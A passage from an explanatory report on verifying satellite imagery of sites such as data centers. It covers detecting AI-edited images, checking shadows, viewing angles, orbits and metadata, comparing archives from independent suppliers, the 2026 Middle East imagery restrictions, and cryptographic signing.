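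Fully regenerated pictures were the second hardest. A generative model that inpaints one area often redraws the entire picture, making small changes everywhere. Someone can then paste just the new area into the original or keep the redrawn picture. If they keep the redrawn picture, the genuine parts also lose their original noise and compression traces, so the false area no longer stands out.

Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in ordinary photographs in *TGIF2*. Existing localizers could find pasted areas but struggled with fully regenerated pictures. Whole-image detectors could recognize these as synthetic but couldn't show which part had changed in meaning. Both did worse on edits made with FLUX.1, a newer family of generators.

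Retraining localizers on regenerated photographs helped, but when Mareen and colleagues tested the retrained localizers on edits in randomly chosen areas, they found that the localizers had partly learned to mark conspicuous objects. A similar bias could be serious in pictures of data centers. A localizer might mark a real hall because it stands out in an empty field, or miss an edit that erased a hall and left nothing conspicuous behind.

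In the Oak Ridge tests, the size of the edit mattered less than its type. The clearest exception was the released version of TruFor, which located larger edits more easily in fully regenerated pictures. These results come from a single inpainting model, RSPaint, so other generators may leave traces that are easier or harder to find.

### Screenshots and recompressed copies

All of these methods work best on the file as the supplier delivered it. Saving a picture again as a JPEG rounds the values in every block again, which makes differences between the original and inserted parts fainter. Resizing blends neighboring pixels, which damages the noise and the old block edges. Taking a screenshot often resizes the picture and saves it again as a JPEG.

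Cropping doesn't alter the remaining pixels unless someone also recompresses the image, but it removes context. It may cut out the hall that a forger copied, or leave too little genuine background for comparison. It also changes how the image lines up with the sensor, so an analyst using a camera fingerprint has to find the right alignment first.

Tests on ordinary photographs show that localizers become less accurate when an image is processed after editing. *SDiFL* (2025) compared localizers on pictures that had passed through social networks including Facebook, Weibo and WeChat, and all of them lost accuracy. In *VeriOrigin* (2026), localizers that rely on accidental traces did worse on every version of the test images distorted by JPEG compression, blur or added noise. That study promotes a rival approach based on watermarks, but its finding agrees with the others. Mareen and colleagues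 found that enlarging pictures with a generative model also significantly weakened the traces, so a sharpened copy like the one of the hangar at Bholari is poorly suited to this kind of analysis.

A clean result from a localizer on a screenshot is therefore very weak evidence that the picture is genuine, since an edited picture might well look clean after the same treatment. Marks on a screenshot are also ambiguous, for the same reasons as in the MH17 pictures.

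The original file doesn't have the damage done by later copying. It may also include the separate bands, so an analyst can check whether a suspicious hall appears consistently in all of them. Abady and colleagues noted in 2022 that forensic software had not yet used such comparisons. Before running a localizer, an investigator who receives only a compressed picture should ask for the original file, as the MH17 investigators did with Russia.

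## Checks against sunlight, orbits and sensor metadata

Even with a poor copy, an investigator can check whether a picture fits the weather and the positions of the sun and satellite at the stated time. Recompression destroys many of the traces that localizers look for, but it doesn't change where the shadows fall. These checks also work on misattributed images, which have no edits for a localizer to find. In 2022 Abady and colleagues listed comparing shadows with the stated time as future work for forensic software, although analysts were already doing it by hand.

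### Shadows

On level ground, the length of a shadow depends on the height of the object and the sun's elevation *e*, its angle above the horizon:

*shadow = height / tan(e)*

The elevation depends in turn on the place, the date and the time:

*sin(e) = sin(φ) × sin(δ) + cos(φ) × cos(δ) × cos(H)*

Here *φ* is the latitude of the site. The date determines *δ*, the latitude where the sun passes directly overhead, which ranges from 23.4° north in late June to 23.4° south in late December. *H* is the time from solar noon, when the sun is highest, converted to an angle at 15° per hour. At solar noon *H* is zero and the formula reduces to *e = 90° − φ + δ*. At 40° north, the noon sun is therefore 73.4° above the horizon in late June and 26.6° in late December, so a 20 m tall data hall casts a noon shadow of about 6 m in June and 40 m in December.

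At that latitude the noon shadow points due north. It points west of north in the morning and east of north in the afternoon, by an angle *A*, where *sin(A) = cos(δ) × sin(H) / cos(e)*. Around noon in late June the shadow turns about 8° in ten minutes, so its direction is a sensitive test of the stated time. In late December it turns less than 3° in ten minutes.

Shadow length is more useful for checking the date, but its precision depends heavily on the season. Around the equinoxes, the hall's noon shadow changes by 0.5 m, one pixel in a sharp commercial image, about every two days. Around the June solstice it barely changes, and a one-pixel error would leave every date from about June 2 to July 10 possible. Each sun angle also occurs twice a year, so shadows on July 17 look almost the same as on May 26, since both dates are 26 days from the solstice.

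Shadows would therefore have been little help in exposing the false dates on Russia's MH17 pictures. At the latitude of the base near Donetsk, a 20 m building casts a noon shadow of about 9.2 m in mid-June and 10.1 m in mid-July, which differ by less than one pixel in a 1 m image. Sloping ground can cause a larger error. If the ground falls away from the sun at 5°, the hall's 40 m winter shadow stretches to about 48 m.

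An investigator can look for a local edit by comparing an object's shadow with those of its neighbors, even without knowing the date. A hall pasted from an afternoon picture into a morning scene will have a shadow that points the wrong way, unless the forger redraws it. A hall copied from elsewhere in the same picture keeps a correct shadow as long as the forger doesn't rotate it. Shadows can also reveal objects that are nearly invisible from above, so a forger who wants to hide such an object has to erase its shadow too. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* describes how investigators recognized a water tower from its long shadow in a black-and-white satellite image from 2012.

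### Lean

An investigator can also calculate how far a tall object should lean away from the satellite. In an image projected onto flat ground, the displacement of its top is

*lean = height / tan(v)*

where *v* is the viewing elevation. The 20 m hall leans 3.5 m at 80° and 20 m at 45°. In a satellite picture of a single site, everything leans in nearly the same direction. In a picture from a low-flying aircraft or drone, objects lean outward from the point directly below the camera.

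Investigators often don't know how tall an object is. Lean and shadow both grow in proportion to height, so dividing one by the other removes it:

*lean / shadow = tan(e) / tan(v)*

When the sun is 40° above the horizon and the satellite is 60° above it, every vertical object on level ground should appear to lean by about half the length of its shadow. If one building has a different ratio from its neighbors, someone may have pasted it in from an image with different angles. The investigator has to measure both distances from the foot of the wall, which can be hard to see when the building leans over it.

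### Moving vehicles and the weather

Some satellites record their color bands a fraction of a second apart, so a moving truck appears in a slightly different place in each band. *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (2024) uses this shift to measure speed, dividing the distance between an object's positions in two bands by the time between them. For adjacent bands in the images it analyzes, that time is about 0.39 s. A truck going 90 km/h travels almost 10 m in that time, so it should leave colored fringes along the road. An image generator doesn't record bands at different times, so it might draw the truck without fringes or with fringes that imply an impossible speed.

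*Velocity Analysis of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (2024) describes a simple way to find moving objects. Subtracting one band from another mostly cancels out fixed features, while an aircraft remains as a bright image beside a dark one. The finished picture may join strips from several exposures, so the time between bands can vary across it. An object that crosses a join can seem to change speed by a factor of 0.5 or 1.5. Aircraft and clouds can also appear to shift between bands because they are high above the ground and the satellite has moved.

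Both studies measure speed and don't test forgeries, so it is unknown how often this check would catch one. The check also needs separate color bands and a moving object. It could not be used on the MH17 pictures, which were gray, and a picture of a data center may contain only parked cars.

Weather records help to test the stated date. Ground stations log cloud, wind and snow, and geostationary weather satellites photograph the same part of the earth every few minutes. Dutch meteorologists used such records to rule out July 18 as the date of the ministry's clear picture of the field at Zaroshchenske. Their finding fits a statement by the commercial reseller Geoserve, reported by the Dutch Public Prosecution Service, that cloud had made its July 18 and 19 images of possible launch sites unusable. An investigator still needs records for the right hour and place, because a satellite can take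 a clear picture through a gap in the clouds.

### Whether the satellite could see the place

The US military publishes orbital elements, short sets of numbers that describe the paths of the satellites it tracks, and free software turns them into positions at a chosen time. The viewing elevation then follows from the satellite's altitude and its distance from the site:

*tan(v) = (cos(γ) − R / (R + a)) / sin(γ)*

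*R* is the earth's radius, about 6,371 km, and *a* is the satellite's altitude. *γ* is the angle at the earth's center between the site and the point directly below the satellite. If the satellite is 480 km up and that point is 281 km from the site, *γ* is about 2.5° and the viewing elevation is about 57.5°.

If the satellite was below the horizon, the caption must be wrong about the satellite, the place or the time. A satellite in view may still not have taken a picture, because satellites record images only 10% to 30% of the time to save energy, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service.

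Analysts can also use orbits to test claims about someone else's satellite. A Russian officer said that an experimental American missile-tracking satellite had flown over southeastern Ukraine from 17:06 to 17:21 Moscow time on the day MH17 was shot down. The satellite tracker Marco Langbroek (2016) checked the two satellites that seemed to fit the description and found that they had passed over more than half an hour before the crash and were south of Australia when it happened. The Russian ministry also said that Ukraine's satellite pictures came from a large American spy satellite. The pictures' times didn't match passes by satellites of that type, but matched passes by three of DigitalGlobe's satellites.

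Orbital elements go out of date when a satellite fires its thrusters. In *SIGINT, IMINT and MH17* (2016), Langbroek could time the passes of some closely tracked spy satellites to within a minute, but those of one that was maneuvering only to within 20 or 30 minutes. At about 7 km per second, a satellite travels thousands of kilometers in that time.

### Langbroek's check of the "two Buks" picture

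The picture that supposedly showed two Buk launchers at Zaroshchenske was labeled "11:32" and dated July 17, 2014, with no time zone. Langbroek assumed UTC+3, the local time in Ukraine, and looked for a Russian imaging satellite in view at 08:32 UTC. Resurs-P1, which takes images with pixels about 1 m across on the ground, matched. It reached its highest point in the sky, 57.5° above the horizon, at 08:32:46 UTC, when it was about 281 km west of the field. Langbroek checked four other Russian satellites, including Persona 2 and Resurs-DK1, and none matched the time.

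Resurs-P1 could therefore have photographed the field at the stated time, but only at a slant. The vehicles in the picture looked to Langbroek as if the camera had been almost straight above them. He built a 3D model of a block 9.9 m long, 3.3 m wide and 3.8 m high, roughly the size of a Buk, and rendered it from 57.5°. The render showed much more of the vehicle's western side than the picture did. The shadows also seemed wrong, because the sun was in the southeast at an elevation of 60.6° and they should have pointed slightly to the left.

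Someone then suggested that the satellite might have taken the picture a little earlier, at 08:32:00, while it was still north of the field. Langbroek repeated the test for that time, with the satellite in the north-northwest at 45.1°. The model still didn't match, and 45° was close to the lowest angle at which the satellite could take pictures.

Langbroek, who tracks satellites, warned repeatedly that he isn't a professional photo interpreter. The vehicles were only a few pixels wide, at the edge of what the satellite could resolve, and the ministry might have resampled the picture before publishing it. He concluded only that there was reason to be very cautious about the images.

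The test was marginal because the vehicle's lean would have covered so few pixels. At 57.5°, a vehicle 3.8 m tall leans 3.8 / tan(57.5°), or about 2.4 m, which is two to three 1 m pixels. The slant also stretches each of the camera's pixels to about 1.4 m in the direction of the lean, so the side of the vehicle would have filled fewer than two of the original pixels. The shadow is even harder to judge because it would have been about 2.1 m long, with its tip only about 1 m to the left. The ministry's blurring of the field would have made both the side and the shadow harder to see. Dill and colleagues also found that someone had removed much of the file's metadata, so investigators had no recorded viewing angles to compare.

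A 20 m hall photographed from the same position would lean about 13 m. Neither blurring nor ordinary orthorectification could plausibly hide that.

Critics mostly attacked the orbital data, which was the most reliable part of the analysis. One argued on Twitter that the published orbit was inaccurate or that the US military had altered it afterward. Langbroek replied in February 2016 on his blog page *Imaging North Korea's new Kwangmyŏngsŏng-4 satellite*. He had saved a copy of the orbital data in July 2014, and it matched the version still online. The data also showed no maneuver around July 17. The critic cited research that found position errors of up to 9.3 km, but an error of that size would change the viewing elevation by less than one degree. For the viewing elevation to reach even 80°, the satellite would have had to pass about 200 km closer to the field.

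A better objection is that the picture might not have come from Resurs-P1. Langbroek chose that satellite because its pass fitted the label, so his test can show only that the label and the picture disagree. An older picture with a false date would also explain the mismatch, even if nobody had pasted in the vehicles.

### Testing metadata fields against one another

When a file comes with metadata, an investigator can check it for contradictions. DigitalGlobe's *QuickBird Imagery Products* (2007) prints the complete metadata for one gray image, which the QuickBird satellite took just east of Cambridge, England, at 10:54:05 UTC on March 14, 2003. The file records many quantities that depend on each other, so an investigator can calculate some of them from the rest.

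| Starting values | Recorded value to test | Calculated value |
|---|---|---|
| 16,132 image lines at 6,900 lines per second | Scan lasted 2.338 s | 2.338 s |
| Time and corner coordinates | Sun at 33.1° elevation, compass direction 157.7° | 33.0° and 157.8° |
| 27,552 by 16,132 pixels, each 0.628 m | Corners 17.3 km and 10.1 km apart | 17.3 km and 10.1 km |
| Camera pointing 9.4° from straight down, altitude 450 km | Satellite elevation between 79.2° and 80.2° | 79.9° |
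| Launch on October 18, 2001, and 93.5 minutes per orbit | Orbit number 7,873 | About 7,885 |

The orbit numbers differ by less than 0.2%, a close match given that the calculation used a rounded orbital period. If someone changed only the date, from March to June, the sun would be about 25° too low for the new date and the orbit number more than 1,000 too small.

Small contradictions in metadata can have innocent causes. In DigitalGlobe's file, two entries for the time of the first image line differ by a millionth of a second, presumably because of rounding. The guide also prints a second file as an example of a map-projected product, but the file itself is labeled as unprojected.

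The next step is to compare the metadata with the picture. According to the Cambridge file, the satellite was in the southeast at about 79.6°. A 20 m building should therefore lean 3.7 m to the northwest and cast a shadow about 31 m long to the north-northwest. Most products also include a camera model, which gives the row and column where any point on the ground should appear:

*row = P1 / P2, column = P3 / P4*

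Each *P* is a 20-coefficient polynomial in latitude, longitude and height. An investigator can calculate where the foot of a wall should appear in the image, then add 20 m to the height and calculate again. The distance between the two positions is the lean the camera model predicts. It should agree with the recorded viewing angles and with the building's lean in the image. CATALYST's *WorldView-3*, a guide to mapping software, lists the coefficient file as a required part of a WorldView-3 product.

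These comparisons can go wrong if the investigator misreads a field. The "azimuth" in one file is the compass direction from the site to the satellite, but in another it may be the direction from the satellite to the site, which reverses the expected lean. Because the earth is curved, the off-nadir angle, measured at the satellite from straight down, and the viewing elevation add up to less than 90°. For a satellite 500 km up, 30° off nadir means a viewing elevation of about 57°, not 60°. SkyFi's *How do I understand the metadata (meta.json) file?* explains that the cloud percentage covers the whole strip from which the supplier cropped the image, so a cloudless picture can correctly come with a figure of 60%.

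### The supplier's catalog

All the values in the tests so far could come from the submitting party's file. With public orbital data, the investigator can independently check whether the named satellite was in the recorded direction at the recorded time. The supplier's catalog is even more useful because it lists individual images.

Vantor, formerly Maxar, gives each image a catalog number that is unique across all its satellites, according to Maxar's *STAC Item Example*. For example, Bellingcat bought part of image 105041001104D000, which shows the Donetsk area, according to Kyiv Post's *Bellingcat group publishes satellite images confirming presence of Buk in eastern Ukraine*. In the company's published examples, numbers beginning with 101 belong to QuickBird, 102 to WorldView-1 and 104 to WorldView-3. A color image with a number beginning with 102 would therefore be suspicious, because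 WorldView-1 records only a gray band. File names can repeat the same information. One from the Polar Geospatial Center (PGC) contains the satellite, the catalog number and the acquisition time twice, so a careless forger may change one copy and forget the others.

Anyone with an account key can look up an image by its catalog number. Maxar's *Search Tutorial* shows a typical record, with the time, the sun angles, the orbit number, the outline of the area covered and a preview picture. A search for an invented number finds nothing. If a forger has used the number of a real image, the investigator can compare the submitted picture with the preview. The tutorial's example is an image of Antarctica that is 98.9% cloud, so the catalog includes at least some very cloudy images, and cloud alone is a weak explanation for a missing record. A real image may also fail to appear because it is restricted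 or because a search filter hides it, as one did with the Bucha picture.

### Forgeries that pass

A falsely dated picture can pass the orbit check by chance. The ministry's "July 14" picture of the base had the label "11:40". Langbroek found that the Russian satellite Persona 2 had passed almost overhead at 08:40:54 UTC that day, which matches the label if it used UTC+3. But the vehicles in the yard showed that the picture was taken before July 2. Many imaging satellites pass over a place at about the same time of day, so an old picture with a new date often still has a plausible time.

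A careful forger can also calculate the correct shadow and lean in advance. The formulas are simple, and 3D modeling software applies them automatically. The forger can also borrow the correct geometry from a real scene, as the Federation of American Scientists did when it used Google's tool to put a fake missile silo beside a genuine one. The coordinates were real, and the genuine silo provided a shadow to copy.

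Metadata is easy to forge unless the supplier has signed it cryptographically. Much of it is plain text that anyone can edit, and a short program could recalculate the sun angles and orbit number to match a new date. Attaching the metadata files from a genuine purchase to a different picture is even easier. All the fields then agree with one another, with the satellite's orbit and with the text of the catalog record. Someone can detect the fake only by comparing the picture with the metadata or with the catalog's preview image.

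Local edits are harder to catch because the edited image keeps the original's true metadata. Suppose a host state buys a real image of its site, erases a new data hall and its shadow, and submits the result with the original files. The satellite did pass at that time, the sun angles are right, the remaining buildings lean as they should, and nothing is left of the hall to measure. Unless the supplier's preview of the original image is sharp enough to show the hall, the investigator needs another image of the site.

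## Comparison with images from other suppliers and dates

Cross-vendor comparison means checking an image against pictures of the same place from other, independent suppliers. A forger can make a single file consistent with the sun's position and the satellite's orbit, but usually has no access to the archives of companies that photographed the same ground on other days. A data hall erased from one picture therefore remains in the other pictures of the site.

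SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* describes a picture with AI-generated smoke and fires that appeared in news reports of a militant attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, on January 29, 2026. Vantor's GeoEye-1 satellite had photographed the airport that day. Stephen Wood of Vantor's news bureau said the features on the ground didn't match and the picture showed the wrong airport.

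### The procedure

Suppose a host state has declared two data halls at a site, and a rival submits a picture dated September 10 that shows a third. The investigator first has to locate the pictured site by matching its roads and neighboring buildings to a map, without relying on the caption. The Niamey picture failed this check, as did the Tehran Times picture of a base in Bahrain that was captioned as Qatar.

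The next step is to collect archive images from just before and just after the claimed date. If the ground is bare on both September 4 and September 19, the third hall is false, because nobody puts up a 200 m building and clears it away in 15 days. If both archive images show the hall, it is probably real, though someone may still have changed smaller details in the image being checked. If the ground is bare on September 4 and a finished hall stands there on September 19, one of the archive images is probably false or misdated.

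The investigator should then order a new image, sent directly by the supplier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives commercial prices of about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so cost should rarely prevent this. A radar image comes from a different kind of sensor and doesn't depend on the weather.

The investigator compares features that change at different speeds. Buildings, roads and foundations should look much the same in pictures taken a few days apart. Because suppliers photograph a site from different angles, comparing where the walls meet the ground is safer than comparing where the roofs appear. Vehicles and piles of soil can move within hours, but they should mostly match in pictures taken minutes apart. This is why DigitalGlobe's picture from the morning of the MH17 crash was such strong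 evidence against the Russian one. Pictures taken a year apart should show vehicles in different positions, but the parked cars in the Bahrain fake had not changed.

### What free images can settle

Sentinel-1 (radar) and Sentinel-2 (optical) image most land regularly but at low resolution. Google Earth's historical imagery is much sharper and is available only for the dates Google has added.

| Claim | Free images | Paid high-resolution images |
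|---|---|---|
| A third large hall exists | Usually enough | Useful for confirmation |
| Construction had begun by a certain month | Usually enough | Needed for the exact stage |
| The roof carries forty coolers | Only if Google Earth has a sharp picture from the right time | Needed |
| Ten trucks stood outside on September 10 | Too coarse, or the wrong date | Enough only if a satellite took a picture that day |

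The Federation of American Scientists used this kind of comparison to check a company's announcements about a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, rather than to examine suspected forgeries. The builder, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024, that work had begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the outline of the site and a dark line across the ground. A sharper Google Earth image from November 16 showed that the line was the start of a road.

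On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. A Google Earth image from April 3 showed that the foundations were still unfinished. That image was taken 18 days before the announcement, so it can't disprove the claim by itself, but later images showed that the steelwork was only nearing completion on August 22. These free images were enough to show that the frame wasn't finished when Khazna made the announcement, though the study allows that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures".

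The Ajman series also contains no image between November 16 and April 3, a gap of more than four months. Sentinel-2 passed over many times in that period, so an investigator could still check for a new building, but perhaps not for anything much smaller.

### Why slow construction helps the checker

A large data center usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Suppose the visible building work takes 12 of those months. Sentinel-2 passes over a given place about every five days, or 73 times a year. If the sky is clear on 40% of the passes, it will collect about 29 usable images of the site in that time. Commercial suppliers may also have sharper images of the site.

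Pictures taken while a hall is being built show the stages of construction in order. Workers clear the ground, lay foundations, raise a steel frame, and add a roof, walls and cooling equipment. A picture of a finished roof can't belong between two pictures of bare steel, so the sequence exposes a genuine picture with a false date. A forger inventing a hall would have to insert the right stage of construction into dozens of earlier images held by several organizations, and a host state hiding a real hall would have to remove it from all of them.

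This advantage disappears for small objects and quick changes. Sentinel-2 can't show individual rooftop coolers, and the small fans on some of them are distinct only in images sharper than 30 cm. Workers can also install or remove equipment between two sharp images. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permits for 15. After complaints, the company began to dismantle the extra ones, and a satellite image from October 19 shows 12. Neither of those images would establish whether a picture of 25 turbines dated July was genuine.

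Demolition makes new images less useful because bare ground could mean that the hall never existed or that the owner tore it down last month. The investigator then has to rely on archived images. Camouflage is a different problem because it appears in every supplier's images. If four companies photograph the same painted sheeting, their matching pictures show only that nobody altered them.

A claim about a single past day is the hardest to check, because investigators can't order new images of that day. To check an accusation that trucks delivered computer chips on a particular afternoon, for example, they need a sharp image from that afternoon, and there may not be one.

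### Clouds and the chance of a second view

If each pass has a chance *p* of a clear sky, and the weather on one pass tells you nothing about the next, the chance of at least one clear view in *n* passes is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each pass has a 40% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five passes is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Sentinel-2 takes about 25 days to make five passes. Planet has more than two hundred satellites and can photograph most of the earth's land once a day, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, so it could make five attempts in five days.

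But cloud tends to persist, and daily passes are more likely than widely spaced ones to fall in the same spell of bad weather. Suppose 40% of passes are still clear on average, but a cloudy pass has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The chance that all five are cloudy is then 0.6 × 0.8⁴, or about 25%, so the chance of at least one clear view is 75%, down from 92% if the passes were independent. In a rainy season with a 10% chance of a clear view per pass, five passes give only a 41% chance even if they are independent, and it takes about 24 to get back to 92%. Adding suppliers on the same day helps less than one might expect, because many imaging satellites pass at about the same time of day and photograph the same cloud.

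Persistent cloud bunches the clear images together but doesn't reduce their average number, so a year of building work still yields about 29 of them. This bunching has little effect on checks of a long construction project, but it matters much more when the question concerns a particular week.

A single successful radar pass provides a second view in any weather. Free radar images can usually show whether a large hall exists, but not how many coolers it has. Europe launched another satellite that supplies these free images, Sentinel-1D, in November 2025, and it produced its first images within about 50 hours, according to DLR, the German space agency. Some commercial radar satellites record much finer detail, but an analyst still has to interpret bright echoes instead of a familiar picture.

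### Whether two suppliers are really independent

Two websites may show the same image. The reseller Apollo Mapping offers images from Airbus, Planet and Vantor, and SkyFi's marketplace draws on more than 50 providers. In the Ajman study, six of the eight images came from Google Earth, and all six carry an Airbus credit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, also used Airbus images, which it bought through Apollo Mapping. An investigator who checked a Google Earth image against one of Epoch's might therefore be comparing two Airbus images.

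Processing can hide the fact that two pictures come from the same source. On February 28, 2026, a color picture of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base appeared on X under the name of MizarVision, the Shanghai company. Wood told SpaceNews that someone had used AI to color a black-and-white picture that Vantor had released earlier that day. SpaceNews attributes the post to MizarVision, but it may have come from the impostor account behind the Ras Laffan picture. A reader could easily have mistaken the two pictures for independent confirmations of the fire, one from an American company and one from a Chinese company.

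An analyst can check whether two pictures come from the same exposure by comparing the satellite, collection time, catalog number and fast-changing details. If every car and wisp of smoke is in the same place, they probably do. A second copy can still help show whether someone altered the first, but it can't show whether the original was accurate.

Suppliers with different satellites may also answer to the same government. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a given supplier has altered or withheld an image. If two suppliers act independently, the chance that both have done so is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But if one government controls both, and there is a 1% chance that it has ordered them to alter or withhold their images, the risk is 1 in 100, and adding more suppliers under its control doesn't reduce it.

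Since 1992, according to CJR, every American imaging company has needed a license that lets the government order it to withhold pictures for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used this power. In October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. A 2020 update limited any restriction to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

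The location of a supplier's servers doesn't determine who controls the supplier. Germany has bought dedicated satellite capacity from Planet's German subsidiary, which will store the data on European servers, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026). But the parent company is American, and the announcement alone doesn't show what would happen if the US government asked it to withhold images.

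A supplier could also, in principle, replace an old image in its archive with an edited one. The altered picture of Volkel Air Base shows that a supplier can sell an edited image without telling the buyer. The simplest protection is to download or buy copies before a dispute begins. Many people already hold copies of Sentinel-2 images, so a change to ESA's version could be found by comparing it with those copies. An expensive commercial image that nobody has bought may exist only on the supplier's servers.

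### The 2026 restrictions on Middle East images

The war with Iran showed how quickly access to these images can shrink.

| Date in 2026 | Supplier | Restriction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Planet | Four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones | To stop adversaries from using them to target allied personnel and civilians |
| March 11 | Planet | Hold extended to 14 days and to all of Iran and nearby allied bases | The same |
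| March | Vantor | Limits on images of American and allied bases | The company's own policy |
| April 4 | Planet | Indefinite hold, backdated to March 8, with case-by-case releases | A request from the US government |
| July 13 | European Union | 24-hour delay for Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 over part of the Gulf of Oman | Security of the EU and its allies, after a US request |

According to The Decoder, Planet and Vantor told The Washington Post in March that they weren't acting on government orders. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet's April email described a government request to all imagery suppliers, but Vantor told CJR that it had received no explicit request. Planet's email and Vantor's statement to CJR could both be true if officials made their wishes known informally, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

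The reasons are also in dispute. CJR found no evidence, as of May, that Iran had used pictures from an American supplier. Sam Lair, the researcher who had analyzed the damaged radar in Qatar, accepted the case for a delay but said two weeks would solve the targeting problem and an indefinite hold might not be necessary. He suspected the real motive was embarrassment over what the pictures had revealed. American images had helped journalists conclude that an American missile was probably responsible for the attack on the girls' school in Minab, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

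The European delay was much narrower. The coordinates in the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) enclose roughly 100,000 square kilometers of open sea. On July 29 the Council of the EU's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) declared the decision's publication null and void, without explaining whether the delay had ended. Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* notes that a delay makes the images much less useful for following events as they happen but leaves the later record intact. A day's wait would not affect a check on a data center. The precedent matters more, because the Sentinel satellites were the obvious alternative to American companies and the EU restricted their images at Washington's request.

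Planet was restoring access by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarizes an opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, describes access as still only partly restored in late November. The restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. The House Intelligence Committee had meanwhile asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

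Some investigators worked around the gap by buying pictures from Airbus or from South Korean and other suppliers, and Bellingcat used Sentinel-1 radar to map damage. Reporters at The Washington Post used satellite pictures released by Iran, which had an obvious interest in exaggerating the damage to American bases. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that they located 128 of these pictures and checked 109 against Sentinel-2. They also overlaid the pictures on the most recent Planet images they could get. The Iranian pictures appeared to be genuine, and the reporters counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites. Ten of the structures were not in Iran's pictures, and the reporters had found them in older Planet images.

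The pictures were real but came from an interested party, and the comparison allowed the reporters to use them. However, it is much easier to confirm from Sentinel-2 images that a large building burned down than that a single antenna was damaged. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that with recent Planet images they could have been more precise and fully confident that the pictures were legitimate.

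A two-week hold on images of a data center would matter little, since the foundations would still be there when the supplier released them. A hold of several months could hide a whole stage of construction until the supplier released its archive. It would also withhold the sharp images from either side of a disputed date, which the investigator needs to check the small, quick changes that free images miss.

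### Chinese and other suppliers

Militarnyi cites Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, as saying that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places after American companies stopped selling pictures of the region. An investigator refused by Planet can therefore often find another source, but buying from it may carry legal risks. On May 8, 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images to Iran, and CJR names MizarVision as one of them.

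Owning satellites doesn't fully remove a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites that record detail as fine as 25 cm, and it decides where they point. But it built them with Iceye, a Finnish company subject to European export controls. Turkey's sharpest optical satellite came from European manufacturers, and Chinese rockets launched Pakistan's recent imaging satellites. Kelevitch argues that the Gulf states have merely "change[d] creditors". That is somewhat too harsh, because a foreign manufacturer can't withhold images as easily as a foreign operator can. The manufacturer may still be able to refuse repairs, software or the next satellite.

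Imagery from a Chinese supplier would be weak evidence on its own in a dispute over an American data center, as would American imagery in a dispute over a Chinese one. Images from one supplier in each country are more useful than images from two suppliers in the same country. If both show the same third hall, the two governments would have had to cooperate on a forgery that harms one of them, which is very unlikely. If they disagree, the investigator knows that one of the images needs explaining and can look for the hall in a European or Korean image, or in radar.

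## Signatures, watermarks and custody records

Comparing images from different suppliers requires a second image, and there may not be one from the right day. A cryptographic signature can be checked with just the file itself, but the check shows only whether anyone has changed the file since the supplier signed it.

### How a signature works

Suppose a supplier sells a picture of a site with two data halls. Before delivery, it runs the file through a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single pixel changes about half of the hash's binary digits, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

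A hash alone offers little protection against a forger. Someone who adds a building to an image can compute the altered file's hash and send it with the file. Capella Space's *Digital signature digest file* describes a file of hashes that the American radar satellite company includes with each order. Despite the file's name, the description mentions no signing key, so the hashes are useful against forgery only to someone who gets them directly from Capella.

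To make a real signature, the supplier encrypts the hash with a private key and publishes a matching public key. RSA, a widely used scheme, does this by raising numbers to powers and keeping remainders. In a toy version, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the picture's hash is 4. The supplier computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The recipient computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the picture's hash. If someone had added a hall to the picture, its hash might be 9, and the check would fail. The forger can calculate the new hash but can't sign it without the private key. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key, but real RSA keys can be more than 1,200 digits long.

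A valid signature shows that the file is unchanged since someone with the private key signed it. If the supplier signed the date and coordinates together with the image, those are unchanged too. A forger can make unsigned metadata pass every consistency test. But the supplier could have signed a synthetic image or a wrong date, and someone else usually writes the caption.

The recipient also needs to know whose key it is. The impostor who posted as MizarVision could have made a pair of keys and called them MizarVision's. To address this, an organization the recipient already trusts can sign a certificate stating that a particular key belongs to a particular company.

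A failed check is weak evidence of forgery. Cropping a picture, adding an arrow or converting it to another format also changes the hash.

### Where to sign

Signing images on the satellite protects them for the longest part of their journey. In *On Trusting Third-party Satellite Data* (2022), Crosby and Brenning proposed a sealed unit that reads each raw frame directly from the sensor, adds the time and the camera's orientation from its own instruments, and signs everything before the satellite's main computer receives it. Malicious code like that planted by Thales on ESA's test satellite could still change the images, but the changed images would fail the signature check.

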